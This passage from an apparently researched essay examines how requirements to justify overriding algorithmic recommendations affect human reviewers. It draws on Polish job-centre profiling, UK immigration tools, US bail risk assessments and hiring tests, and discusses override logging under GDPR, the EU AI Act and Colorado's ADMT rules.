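From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a computerised questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three groups, called profiles. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by the University of Warsaw sociologists Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, describes how it worked.

The questionnaire had 24 questions. The software filled in eight of the answers, such as the person's age, education and time out of work, from existing records. The counsellor asked the rest in an interview and picked the closest match from a fixed set of answers. Each answer had a score, and the software combined the scores into two measures, "distance from labour market" and "job readiness", which determined the profile.

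| Profile | Assessed chances of finding work | Access to help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | Best | Limited, but including subsidies for starting a business |
| Second | Average | The widest range of services |
| Third | Worst | Almost none in practice |

About a third of unemployed people were in the third profile. They were formally eligible for two special programmes or outsourced services, but few job centres offered either.

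Nobody could appeal against a profile. The ministry also advised counsellors to hide the questions and possible answers from the people they interviewed, so that people couldn't tailor their answers to get more help. One person told the researchers that he or she didn't know which profile the counsellor had assigned, or what the profiles were. The counsellor was therefore often the only person who could notice and correct a wrong result.

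### Why counsellors rarely changed a profile

A counsellor who disagreed with the software could change the profile, but had to type a justification. A message highlighted in green reminded her that the system recorded all changes.

According to ministry figures that Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite, 49.3% of counsellors had changed a profile at least once, but they had changed only 0.58% of all profiles. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor. If each counsellor had profiled that many, 0.58% would be on average between one and two changes per counsellor, or about three for each counsellor who had made any. About half the counsellors therefore knew how to change a profile and had been willing to, but they seem to have done so only a few times.

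The researchers give two reasons why the justification requirement discouraged changes. Writing a justification took time, and the ministry could check up on counsellors because the system showed every change. In the model, both are part of *c*, the burden of explaining an override.

Counsellors had little time for each interview. In December 2014 the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to ask. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. One understaffed job centre processed 60 to 70 people a day. If a justification took five minutes to write, as in the invented benefits office, a single change would have nearly doubled the average interview.

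The worry about ministerial control also had some basis. The figures on changed profiles come from a 2015 letter from the ministry to job centre directors, so the directors knew that the ministry was counting the changes. A 2014 ministry report on the reasons for changing profiles also suggests that somebody read at least some of the justifications. Neither document is evidence that the ministry punished anyone for a change. But a counsellor who saw the green message could not know whether her explanation would be used to improve the questionnaire or to judge her.

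The training materials told counsellors that they could change a profile if they sensed a discrepancy between a person's attitude and his answers. This advice presented overrides as a way to deal with dishonest clients, and it offered less support to a counsellor who believed her client and thought the scoring was wrong.

Counsellors also had reasons unrelated to the form for not changing profiles. They met people in the second profile as often as once a week, but some people in the third only twice a year, so moving someone from the third to the second could mean much more work. One counsellor called it "a big plus" that she didn't have to take care of people in the third profile, because this left her time for those she could help. Her own benefit from correcting a mistaken profile (*B* in the model) may have been close to zero or negative.

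Job centres sometimes didn't need an override to give people in the first profile services meant for the second, because the law allowed this in exceptional cases. A senior manager described telling staff to use this exception for motivated clients, because doing so improved the job centre's employment figures and earned it bonuses. The clients' profiles stayed the same, so these cases didn't add to the override rate.

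It is therefore impossible to say how much of the low rate was due to the form. Simple trust in the software is an unlikely explanation, though. In *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) report that counsellors were critical of the algorithm but still reluctant to contradict it. They conclude that this reluctance depended on context, including national policy and how each job centre was organised. They discuss electronic surveillance, the role of managers, working conditions and how much responsibility for the decision different counsellors felt. The same text box might therefore have deterred counsellors much more in one job centre than in another.

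### Changing the answers instead of the result

Counsellors could also influence a profile through how they asked the questions and which answers they ticked, and the log of changes didn't cover this.

Counsellors could not always record the difficulty a client described. One question, about what made it hard for the client to take up work, had 22 possible answers. None was homelessness or a criminal record, although clients kept mentioning both. A counsellor told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that for a homeless client she ticked "too much competition" if the lack of an address put employers off. If the problem was personal hygiene, she ticked a lack of job-seeking skills and self-presentation. Other counsellors asked further questions until they found a difficulty that was on the list, such as poor health.

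Conditional answers caused similar problems. Another question asked what people were able or ready to do to improve their chances of finding work, and one option was commuting for more than an hour and a half each way. If someone would do that only for a well-paid job, the counsellor had to decide within seconds whether that counted as being ready. Counsellors could also skip a question if they thought they knew the answer. For instance, they might conclude that a person lacked motivation because he had refused job offers before. Clients couldn't correct any of this because they couldn't see the screen.

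In these examples, the counsellor interprets an answer without necessarily aiming for a particular profile. But the researchers also found staff who made sure a homeless person ended up in the third profile, whatever the automatic score. Their 2022 paper describes "invisible discretionary practices" through which counsellors worked around the algorithm without openly correcting it.

The model of the reviewer's threshold left out the option of changing an answer. Suppose again that *B* and *L* are both 10, and that the effort is 4 for explaining an override and 0.5 for ticking a different answer. A counsellor who can only override openly needs to be 70% sure that the result is wrong. If she can change an answer instead, she needs to be only 52.5% sure, close to the 50% she would need without any form. The justification rule then hardly reduces the number of corrections, but it shifts them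 from recorded overrides to changed answers, which nobody counts.

In that case, the official override rate would understate how often counsellors disagreed with the software. If they had corrected four results by changing the answers for every one they overrode openly, the true rate of disagreement would have been 2.9% instead of 0.58%. Nobody has measured the actual ratio.

Changing the answers to correct the result also damages the data more than an ordinary override does. An override keeps the original answers alongside the software's result and the counsellor's decision, so an engineer can see the disagreement and look for its cause. If a counsellor ticks "too much competition" for a homeless person, the record contains a false answer and a result that she appears to accept. Anyone who used those records to improve the questionnaire would conclude that competition was a common obstacle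 and miss that homelessness was not on the list.

A counsellor who makes a quiet correction may be helping someone whom the questionnaire treats unfairly, or acting on a prejudice about who deserves help. An open override would at least require her to write down a reason that somebody could challenge.

An organisation that requires justification for overrides should therefore also check the inputs that reviewers control. It could log answers that reviewers change after seeing the result, or ask a sample of clients whether the recorded answers match what they said. The log would miss a counsellor who knows which answers produce the profile she wants and enters them the first time. Asking clients could reveal this, but only if they are allowed to see the recorded answers.

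### Rejecting recommendations at the UK Home Office

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). IPIC applies rules to migrants' records and recommends which immigration action an official should consider next. The official accepts the recommendation if she thinks the action is appropriate and rejects it if not.

Most public information about the design comes from documents that the campaign group Privacy International obtained through freedom-of-information requests. The group's *Automating the hostile environment* reports that officials have to explain their decision only when they reject a recommendation. Officials also have more time to change a rejection than an acceptance. The group argues that both features push officials towards accepting, especially when they face backlogs and demanding targets.

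The explanation requirement is the same one-sided rule as in the invented benefits office, and should have the same effect on the threshold. The effect of the time limits is harder to predict. The longer window for undoing a rejection might make an unsure official feel safer rejecting, but it also gives a manager more time to ask her to reconsider. An official who accepts by mistake has less time to notice, which may matter most for the migrant.

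The Home Office, however, says in a statement quoted in the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024) that there are no targets for how many of the tool's recommendations officials accept or reject, and that it encourages them to reject a recommendation when the action isn't appropriate. It adds that accepting a recommendation doesn't by itself start the action, because staff still have to enter it in the main casework system. This step gives an official another chance to notice a mistake, but she might equally treat it as copying out a decision she has already made.

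The statement about targets is consistent with Privacy International's account, because an office can have no target for acceptances and still expect officials to finish a certain number of cases. If a rejection takes five minutes longer than an acceptance, officials can meet a target for completed cases more easily by accepting recommendations, even if no manager has asked them to.

The two sides also disagree about what IPIC recommends. The Home Office says it only helps decide which case to work on next, not whether to grant an application or bail. Privacy International points to training materials that mention the EU Settlement Scheme, bail conditions and the removal of people from the UK. A wrongly accepted recommendation might waste an official's time if the tool only orders a queue, but it can contribute to someone losing the right to stay if the tool shapes decisions about removal.

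The ICO accepted the Home Office's description in November 2024, in a dispute over whether the department could withhold parts of the documents. It did not rule on whether officials review recommendations properly.

Privacy International raised that issue with the regulator on 18 August 2025. Its *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025) covers IPIC and a second tool, which recommends whether people on immigration bail should keep wearing GPS ankle tags. The group claims that unclear guidance and "design nudges" lead officials to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. It also argues that human review may in some cases be so limited that the decisions are in effect fully automated, which data protection law restricts.

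Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reported that month that the regulator was investigating. The 94-page complaint asks the regulator to stop the Home Office from processing personal data with the two tools. At the end of May 2026, Privacy International's page about the complaint still gave no outcome. The Home Office made its statement about targets during the earlier dispute, not in response to the complaint.

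IPIC is good evidence that a government department has built a one-sided requirement into software that affects people's lives. We don't yet know whether the requirement makes officials reject too few recommendations. To find out, someone would have to re-examine a sample of accepted recommendations. The Home Office said in a November 2023 reply to a freedom-of-information request, quoted by the ICO, that it checks its data and rules every year using random samples. But checking whether a rule works as written is different from checking whether an official should have rejected the recommendation it produced.

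### A target for staying close to the prediction

An organisation can also discourage overrides without requiring a form, by judging employees on how far their decisions depart from the software's prediction. Former employees of naviHealth, a subsidiary of the US insurer UnitedHealth, say it judged them this way.

naviHealth managed care for older patients recovering in nursing homes and rehabilitation centres. Its algorithm, nH Predict, estimated how many days each patient would need to stay. Casey Ross and Bob Herman, of the health news site STAT, reported on internal documents in *UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm to cut off Medicare patients' rehab care* (2023). They wrote that naviHealth's 2023 target was to keep stays within 1% of the days the algorithm predicted. Former employees told them that staff who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal, even if the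 extra days were justified.

Suppose an employee with such a target handles 100 patients, each with a predicted stay of 20 days. A 1% margin on the total of 2,000 days gives her 20 extra days to distribute. Two patients who each need another ten days would use all of them, and she would have to offset any further extension with a shorter stay for someone else, even if she had an excellent written reason for it. This is a form of outcome accountability, except that she is judged on how closely her total matches the algorithm's prediction instead of on the outcome.

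Families of two patients who died sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023, alleging that the company used the algorithm to deny care patients were entitled to. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims but let two go ahead, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

UnitedHealth denies the allegations. It says that the tool only serves as a guide to the care a patient may need and doesn't make coverage decisions. It says it bases coverage on the terms of the patient's plan and the criteria of Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. That could accurately describe the official procedure even if the former employees are right about the pressure on staff. The accounts conflict over whether an employee could depart from the tool's prediction without harming her position.

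The lawsuit also claims that the algorithm has an error rate of 90%, because about nine in ten appeals against denials succeeded. But only around 0.2% of patients appealed, and they probably had stronger cases than most. The 90% figure suggests that some patients lost care they should have received, but it is no better an estimate of the algorithm's accuracy than a log of overrides would be.

### Warnings about unusual judgments in China

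Chinese courts use software that finds similar past cases and can warn that a judgment departs from them. The Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence in the Judicial Field* (2022) include such warnings among the uses of AI that courts should support. The warnings are listed under court management, together with automatic checks for irregular conduct and measures against corruption. This suggests that they are meant at least partly to help superiors supervise judges.

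Under the same document, AI may only assist judges and must never decide in their place, and users can choose whether to accept its help. But a few months earlier, Stephen Chen had reported in the South China Morning Post that judges had to consult the system on every case and explain in writing if they rejected its recommendation (*China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system, advising judges and streamlining punishment*, 2022). Practice may well differ between courts, so his article is weak evidence about what an individual judge has to do.

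A judge who receives a deviation warning learns that her sentence is unusual compared with earlier ones, but not whether those were right or whether her case differs from them in a way the software didn't register. The warning may help her if she has overlooked a relevant precedent, but it also gives her a reason to disregard anything unusual she has noticed about the defendant, particularly when her superiors can see the warning too.

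The standard can also shift as judges respond to it. Suppose sentences for an offence range from two to six years, and judges move the most unusual ones closer to the average to avoid warnings. The next set of past cases then has a narrower range, so a sentence that used to be acceptable triggers a warning. Sentences would become more consistent, which is a legitimate aim, but this would be a success by the software's measure even if the average sentence was too harsh.

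### The missing comparison

None of these case reports compares reviewers who had to explain overrides with similar reviewers who didn't. The Polish figures come closest to a measurement, but like any override rate, 0.58% could mean that counsellors caught nearly every error or that they missed most of them. The counsellors' critical view of the algorithm makes it less plausible that they caught nearly every error, but it doesn't show how many more they would have corrected if they hadn't had to fill in the form.

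Case reports are also a selective sample. Researchers, journalists and campaigners look into an office because they suspect a problem, and an office where a justification rule works well is unlikely to attract a complaint or a lawsuit. The reports are therefore more useful for learning how a rule can fail, as with the answers that Polish counsellors ticked, than for estimating how often it does.

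The Polish ministry could have tested the form's effect at little cost by removing the text box and the green message in a randomly chosen half of job centres. Workload, the questionnaire and the rules on access to services would have been similar on average in both groups. A higher override rate in the centres without the box and message would have shown that they deterred counsellors from changing profiles. To judge whether the deterred changes were good or bad, the ministry would have needed independent assessors to interview a sample of jobseekers from both groups again, including some whose profile nobody had changed. Comparing the assessors' answers with those the counsellors had ticked would also have shown whether the form led counsellors to adjust the questionnaire answers instead of overriding the profile.

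## Court and hiring data on the quality of overrides

The Polish figures don't show whether the form mostly prevented good corrections or bad ones. Data from courts and employers come closer to answering this because later events, such as whether a released defendant returns to court or a new employee quits, can show who was right.

### Bail decisions and risk scores

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial in jail. She can release him without conditions, release him with conditions such as regular check-ins, set money bail or detain him. Most courts give her a *pretrial risk assessment*, which uses facts such as his criminal record to score how likely he is to miss a hearing or get arrested again. Some tools also turn the score into a recommendation to release or detain, which requires deciding how much risk is acceptable. The judge is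 usually allowed to reject the recommendation.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases heard by 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, the algorithm's recommendation, and details the algorithm did not use, such as whether the defendant was homeless. They could override the recommendation for any reason, and did so in 18% of cases. The override rate was 12% when the algorithm recommended release and 54% when it recommended detention.

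### Outcomes seen only for released defendants

Researchers can't simply count a judge's errors, because nobody observes what the defendants she jailed would have done if released.

Judges also differ in strictness. One who releases only the safest half of defendants will see little misconduct, but that doesn't mean she is good at telling risky defendants from safe ones. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of them miss a hearing or get arrested. At the same rate, the algorithm would have released the 80 with the lowest risk scores. If fewer than 14 of those would have missed a hearing or been arrested, the algorithm's selection was better than hers. A judge who ranks defendants by risk the same way as the algorithm, but releases more or fewer of them, performs the same as the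 algorithm in this comparison.

She jailed some of the 80 whom the algorithm would have released, so there is no record of how they would have behaved if released. The researchers used other judges' decisions to estimate this. The court assigned cases almost at random within each shift, so the judges saw similar mixes of defendants, and some judges released nearly everybody with a low score. For each cutoff score, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate for defendants below the cutoff against the misconduct rate among those released. They then extended the trend line to a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct rate for the whole group, including the people whom stricter judges jailed.

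Without the random assignment, the data would have been consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of the judges doing worse than the algorithm, depending on what one assumes about the jailed defendants.

### How the judges compared with the algorithm

The researchers estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, misconduct among the defendants they released was 2.4 percentage points higher than if the algorithm had released the same number of people. About 69% did worse than if they had picked defendants at random.

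Of the defendants whom the judges released, 15.9% got into trouble. The researchers estimate that 14.7% would have done so if the judges had released everyone. If both figures are right, the jailed defendants were on average less risky than the released ones, which means the judges did worse than chance. However, the difference between the two figures is small compared with the margin of error. The 69% is also imprecise, with a standard error of 14 points and a 95% confidence interval from about 41% to 97%.

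The estimate that 90% of judges do worse than the algorithm has a standard error of 6 percentage points, so it is also uncertain whether any judges do better. The evidence that some judges are better than others is firmer, because a judge's results in the first half of her cases helped to predict her results in the second half.

The average judge in this city resembles the model's overconfident reviewer. A rule that made overriding harder would probably have reduced misconduct among the defendants she released. But the rule would deter only some of her overrides, and if those were her better ones, her decisions could get worse.

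### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues split the judges into those who were very likely to do worse than the algorithm and the rest, whom they call high-skill. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar scores and records, so a manager reading a log of their overrides couldn't have told them apart. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, but this was the only clear link among the eight characteristics tested, so it may be due to chance.

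The difference seems to lie in how the judges used information that the algorithm did not have. The researchers trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the facts that the algorithm did have. High-skill judges made better decisions than the model predicted for them, which suggests that the additional information they used was helpful. The other judges made worse decisions than the model predicted for them. They were harsher on defendants who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were also more willing to release defendants whose reports listed aggravating factors, which did predict misconduct.

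After hearing the case of an unrelated defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial, the less skilled judges also released fewer people. Their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while that of the high-skill judges hardly changed. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the high-skill ones reported giving more weight to mental health, drug problems and financial resources, and less to race.

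Written reasons might expose some of these errors. If "no telephone" kept appearing as a reason, an auditor could check whether it predicts anything. But a judge who was still thinking about a violent case from the day before would be unlikely to say so, and might write "public safety" instead. A demanding form might also deter some of the better overrides first, because "no telephone" is quicker to write than an explanation of why drug treatment would make a release safe. Angelova and colleagues suggest giving judges regular feedback about released defendants who got into trouble, so the judges can learn which facts matter.

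### Managers who overrule a hiring test

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied the same question for managers at 15 firms that employed low-skilled service workers. The firms introduced a job test for applicants but let managers hire against its recommendation. According to an abstract of the study, the firms' 131 locations received the test at different times, so the researchers could compare hiring with and without it. They judged the quality of a hire by how long the person stayed in the job.

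Among managers with similar applicants, those who appeared to hire against the test more often made worse hires on average. If they had overruled the test because they had information it didn't capture, their hires should have been better. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken, and not only because they have such information.

As with bail, some outcomes are missing, because nobody can observe how long a rejected applicant would have stayed. The study also compares managers rather than individual overrides, so some of the exceptions may have been good ones. An unpleasant workplace could cause both frequent exceptions and short stays, because its manager might have to hire whoever is willing to come and her staff might leave sooner. Comparing managers with similar applicants reduces this problem but may not remove it.

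Medical research is more mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite one study in which most departures from a guideline on irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification. In another, doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less than other people did, perhaps because they had more expertise.

### What the algorithm leaves out

All these comparisons depend on the chosen outcome. An algorithm that predicts missed hearings and arrests has an advantage on those measures over a judge who is trying to achieve something else. The judge might release a mother despite a slightly higher risk because her children would otherwise go into care, and that override could count as an error on the same measures.

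The objection is weaker than usual in the mid-Atlantic city, where bail judges are legally supposed to consider a defendant's circumstances only as far as they bear on the risk of misconduct. Angelova and colleagues also checked whether the judges were concentrating on the worst kinds of misconduct, but the results were similar when they counted only missed hearings, only new arrests or only violent arrests. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. The judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to treat white and non-white defendants more equally, so a preference for racial fairness is unlikely to explain the other judges' poor results.

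These checks test whether judges did the job the law gave them, but not whether the law is right to ignore the children. New arrests are also an imperfect measure of crime because they partly reflect where police look for it, a criticism that Esthappan (2024) discusses in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*.

Overrides are harder to evaluate when reviewers have aims beyond the predicted outcome. Judges may weigh several aims when they pass sentence, which makes it hard to measure how overrides affect accuracy, according to Angelova and colleagues. In hiring, a manager might reasonably prefer an excellent employee for one year to a mediocre one for three. A useful record would therefore show whether the reviewer thinks the prediction is wrong or accepts it but thinks something else matters more. Data on later outcomes can test the first claim, but the second is a question of law or policy.

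### How often judges depart

Judges differ greatly in how closely they follow recommendations to release. The RAND report *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024) found that 15% of judges followed release recommendations less than 40% of the time, and 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. Half of this variation was unrelated to anything the researchers observed about the judges.

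Judges who usually followed the recommendations released more than three times as many defendants as those who rarely did. Yet defendants assigned to the two groups of judges reoffended at the same rate. In these courts, overriding recommendations to release seems to have put many people in jail without making the public measurably safer.

The Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* covers 251,917 arraignments (first court appearances) from 2021 to 2023. The city's tool recommended release without conditions in 88% of cases. Judges followed that recommendation in 83% of misdemeanour cases, 51% of nonviolent felonies and 30% of violent felonies. For violent felonies, their decisions differed by race.

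| Defendants charged with a violent felony | Tool recommended unconditional release | Of these, judge agreed | Of these, judge set bail or ordered detention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 78% | 26% | 44% |
| Hispanic | 78% | 32% | 39% |
| White | 77% | 43% | 29% |

New York's tool estimates only whether people will return to court. Judges may have had other concerns in violent cases, so the low rate of agreement doesn't prove that they were wrong. The racial gap is harder to defend. The Data Collaborative for Justice links it to judges overrating risk factors that are correlated with race. For example, judges were less likely to follow a recommendation to release if the defendant had earlier convictions or no stable home, although the tool had already taken both into account.

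"Prior convictions" would look like a good reason on an override form, but the algorithm already includes them, so the override counts them twice. Anyone who reads these reasons therefore needs to know which factors the algorithm includes.

### A duty to give reasons in Kentucky

Before June 2011, consulting a defendant's risk score was optional for Kentucky judges, and they received no recommendation. House Bill 463 then required them to consider the score and made release without money bail the default for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. Judges could deviate from the default but had to give a reason, according to Albright's slides *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*.

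This requirement is one-sided. It may also have been very easy to meet, since giving a reason took seconds if a phrase such as "flight risk" was enough.

The rule did not stop judges from overriding the default. Stevenson and Doleac report in a 2018 brief for the American Constitution Society that the median judge overruled it for about two thirds of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. The release rate for these defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the default, but it rose by four, from 63% to 67%.

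The law did affect bail decisions. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compared low-risk and moderate-risk cases, which had a lenient default, with high-risk cases, which did not, before and after the change. Decisions not to set money bail became about 50% more common in the cases with the default. The release rate could still rise by much less, because some defendants who are given money bail pay it and are released.

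Part of the 50% increase could have come from judges who had ignored the scores until the law required them to consult them. After allowing for this, Albright attributes a 30–40% increase to the recommendations themselves, for defendants near the boundary between moderate and high risk. Albright argues that a recommendation to release reduces the judge's liability, because some of the blame falls on whoever designed the recommendation if the defendant commits a crime. This explanation is similar to McLaughlin and Spiess's model, in which a failed override carries an additional loss.

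The duty to give a reason is a second possible explanation. It took effect at the same time as the default, so Albright's estimate includes any effect it had. Separating the two effects would require data from courts that had the default without the duty. The Kentucky data can show at most that the two together changed a substantial minority of decisions.

Requiring judges to give reasons didn't make their overrides even-handed. Albright reports in slides that judges deviated from the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score. The law's effect also didn't last, according to an evaluation by Stevenson that Esthappan cites. Judges' use of the assessments rose sharply, then fell just as sharply when official support for them faded. Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices* adds that nobody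 oversaw how judges used or rejected the assessments. If no one read the reasons, judges had little incentive to take more care with them.

### The reasons judges give

In *Detention or Dissent*, Torres, Vaughn and Williams (2025) observed 330 virtual detention hearings in one New Jersey courtroom and examined the reasons judges gave for departing from the risk assessment. Judges often departed from it, and most defendants, including some with lower risk scores, ended up in jail or under the strictest form of monitoring. Departures were more likely if the defendant faced more charges or was already under monitoring.

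The hearings show that judges can depart often from recommendations even when they state reasons. The study had no comparison group of judges without a duty to give reasons, so it can't show what effect that duty has. Detention hearings probably also involve more serious cases than ordinary bail decisions, so the rate of departure may not be typical even of New Jersey.

A stated reason may also have little to do with how a judge reached her decision. Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large criminal courts and found that they cited risk scores selectively, to legitimise punitive decisions. They were trying to get through heavy caseloads, protect the public and withstand public scrutiny. A rule that requires reasons only for overrides would not reveal this practice, because a judge who cites a high score as her reason for detention appears to be following the system.

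### Why the same rule may affect clerks more than judges

Polish counsellors and Kentucky judges both had to give reasons for overriding a recommendation, but the counsellors hardly ever overrode one, while the median judge overrode most of the lenient defaults. The systems and decisions differ too much for a precise comparison, but the gap is so large that the duty to give reasons can't have discouraged overrides equally in both places.

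Giving a reason for an override is probably less work for a judge than it was for a counsellor, who had to interrupt a short interview to type one. In the hearings Esthappan describes, judges routinely discuss the factors in a case aloud before they rule, so explaining an override adds little to what they already do.

Judges also have less to fear than Polish counsellors from whoever reads their reasons. The ministry could check up on the counsellors, but bail judges are independent and rarely face sanctions for rejecting a score. Garrett and Monahan (2020) point out in *Judging Risk* that criminal justice lacks basic rules on risk assessments, including standards for how higher courts should review their use. According to earlier research that Esthappan cites, some judges resent the scores as a check on their discretion and ignore them. Judges may worry most about the public reaction when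 a released defendant commits a violent crime, and logging departures from the scores does little to change that.

In the mid-Atlantic city, a pretrial services officer could recommend overriding the algorithm before a case reached the judge, but only in specific situations and with a supervisor's approval. Officers did so in about 8% of cases, nearly always to recommend detaining someone the algorithm would have released. Judges, who needed nobody's approval, departed from the algorithm's recommendation in 18% of cases, and almost half of those departures were towards release.

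The list of permitted situations may explain part of this difference, if it consisted mainly of warning signs such as threats to a witness. But supervisors may also find it easier to approve a stricter decision than a more lenient one. Employees who need permission to override could then learn to ask for it only when they want to be stricter than the software. In the benefits office, the team leader would see many overrides refusing applications the system had approved, and few granting applications it had refused.

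## What the law requires to be recorded

If the applicant in the benefits office challenges the refusal, the office may have to show that the caseworker really reviewed his case. European law places stricter duties on decisions made by a machine alone than on decisions in which a person played a real part. An employer or agency that wants to avoid the stricter duties therefore needs evidence of what its reviewers did, and its software can easily produce a log of overrides.

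However, the log may be little help in this dispute. People are most likely to complain when the system recommended a refusal and the reviewer agreed, and an office that records only overrides has no entry for that case.

### When a decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. It allows exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents, but even then they can ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

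An organisation can't avoid Article 22 just by having an employee click "accept". In *Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* (2018), the EU's data protection authorities say that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. They also tell organisations to record how far people are involved and at what stage. That record describes the procedure, so it can't show what happened in a particular case.

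In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Article 22 can apply to a score even when another organisation uses it to make the final decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a loan applicant, and a lender had then refused the loan. The Court held that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The Court was also concerned that there would otherwise be a gap in legal protection, because the agency could say it had made no decision and the lender might be unable to explain the score.

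The judgment doesn't set an override rate above which a lender no longer draws strongly on a score. A lender that departs from one score in five has a better argument than one that never does. But a low override rate is ambiguous, since a careful loan officer may check every file and find that the score is usually right. To prove that, the lender would need a record of what she checked before she agreed.

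### Meaningful involvement in the UK

*The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) explains that Article 22C of the UK GDPR has applied since 5 February 2026 to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. People affected have a right to information about the decision, and can make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. These safeguards don't cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if AI materially influenced them.

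A public body therefore has fewer duties if it can show that its officials' involvement was meaningful. Privacy International's complaint about IPIC disputes this kind of claim. The ICO's *Guidance on AI and Data Protection*, which predates Article 22C, warns that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its outputs. By that standard, an organisation most needs to document the cases in which reviewers accept the system's output.

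Decisions outside Article 22C must still meet the ordinary standards of public law. A public authority must take reasonable steps to obtain the information it needs, a duty the House of Lords set out in the *Tameside* case in 1976. Huq argues that an authority relying substantially on AI should also ask whether the system is suitable and reliable. The courts intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries made. Still, if Huq is right, an authority might find it hard to defend its reliance on a system if its own override log contained repeated evidence of outdated tax data and nobody had read it.

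### Oversight and logs in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse an output. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

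Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, including those that help identify risks and monitor how the system operates. An override could easily be such an event, but the article doesn't expressly require an entry for each override or a written reason for it. Developers and users must keep the logs they control for an appropriate period of at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise.

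The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a camera to a database. In general, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, and the Act explicitly requires the log to identify them, even though they agreed with the machine.

Article 86 also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on a high-risk system's output, if the decision significantly affects them and they think it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. If an office recorded reasons only for overrides, it would have none on file for a recommended refusal that a caseworker accepted. It would have to ask the caseworker to reconstruct them, perhaps months and hundreds of files later.

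These high-risk duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, such as hiring and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### Colorado's presumption of influence

By contrast, Colorado's Automated Decision-Making Technology (ADMT) Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, can apply even when a person reviews each output, as Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) points out. Coverage depends on whether the output "materially influences" an important decision, such as whether to hire someone. Under the statutory definition, quoted in the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), the output must be more than a trivial ("de minimis") factor in the decision and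 must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending.

It is hard to prove what influenced a recruiter. The rules that the department adopted on 19 November 2026 therefore presume that a score, rank, classification or recommendation about a person influenced the decision if the employer reviewed it "before or during the decision-making process" (quoted in Staney, 2026, *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*). The employer then has to rebut the presumption.

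Earlier drafts were narrower. The October version would have applied only if the decision-maker had seen the output and the decision matched it, according to National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026). Staney describes the adopted rule as applying as soon as a recruiter sees the score. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado's New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) likewise says that an output may count if the decision-maker reviewed it, and does not mention a match.

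The adopted rules list several kinds of evidence that can help an employer rebut the presumption, according to Staney:

- The decision-maker independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the output.
- She had the time reasonably necessary to do so.
- She had the authority to conduct her own review.
- She had the relevant expertise.
- The employer made a decision that was inconsistent with the output.

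One example in the rules is a hiring manager who looks at work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their AI scores. The presumption applies, but she can probably rebut it with evidence of her review. She can't rebut it if she simply hires the top name on a ranked list.

The requirement about time is unusual and useful. A Polish job counsellor with five minutes per interview had the authority to change a profile, but would have struggled to show she had enough time to question it. A Colorado employer that measures recruiters by how fast they clear applications may be creating evidence that they lack enough time for review.

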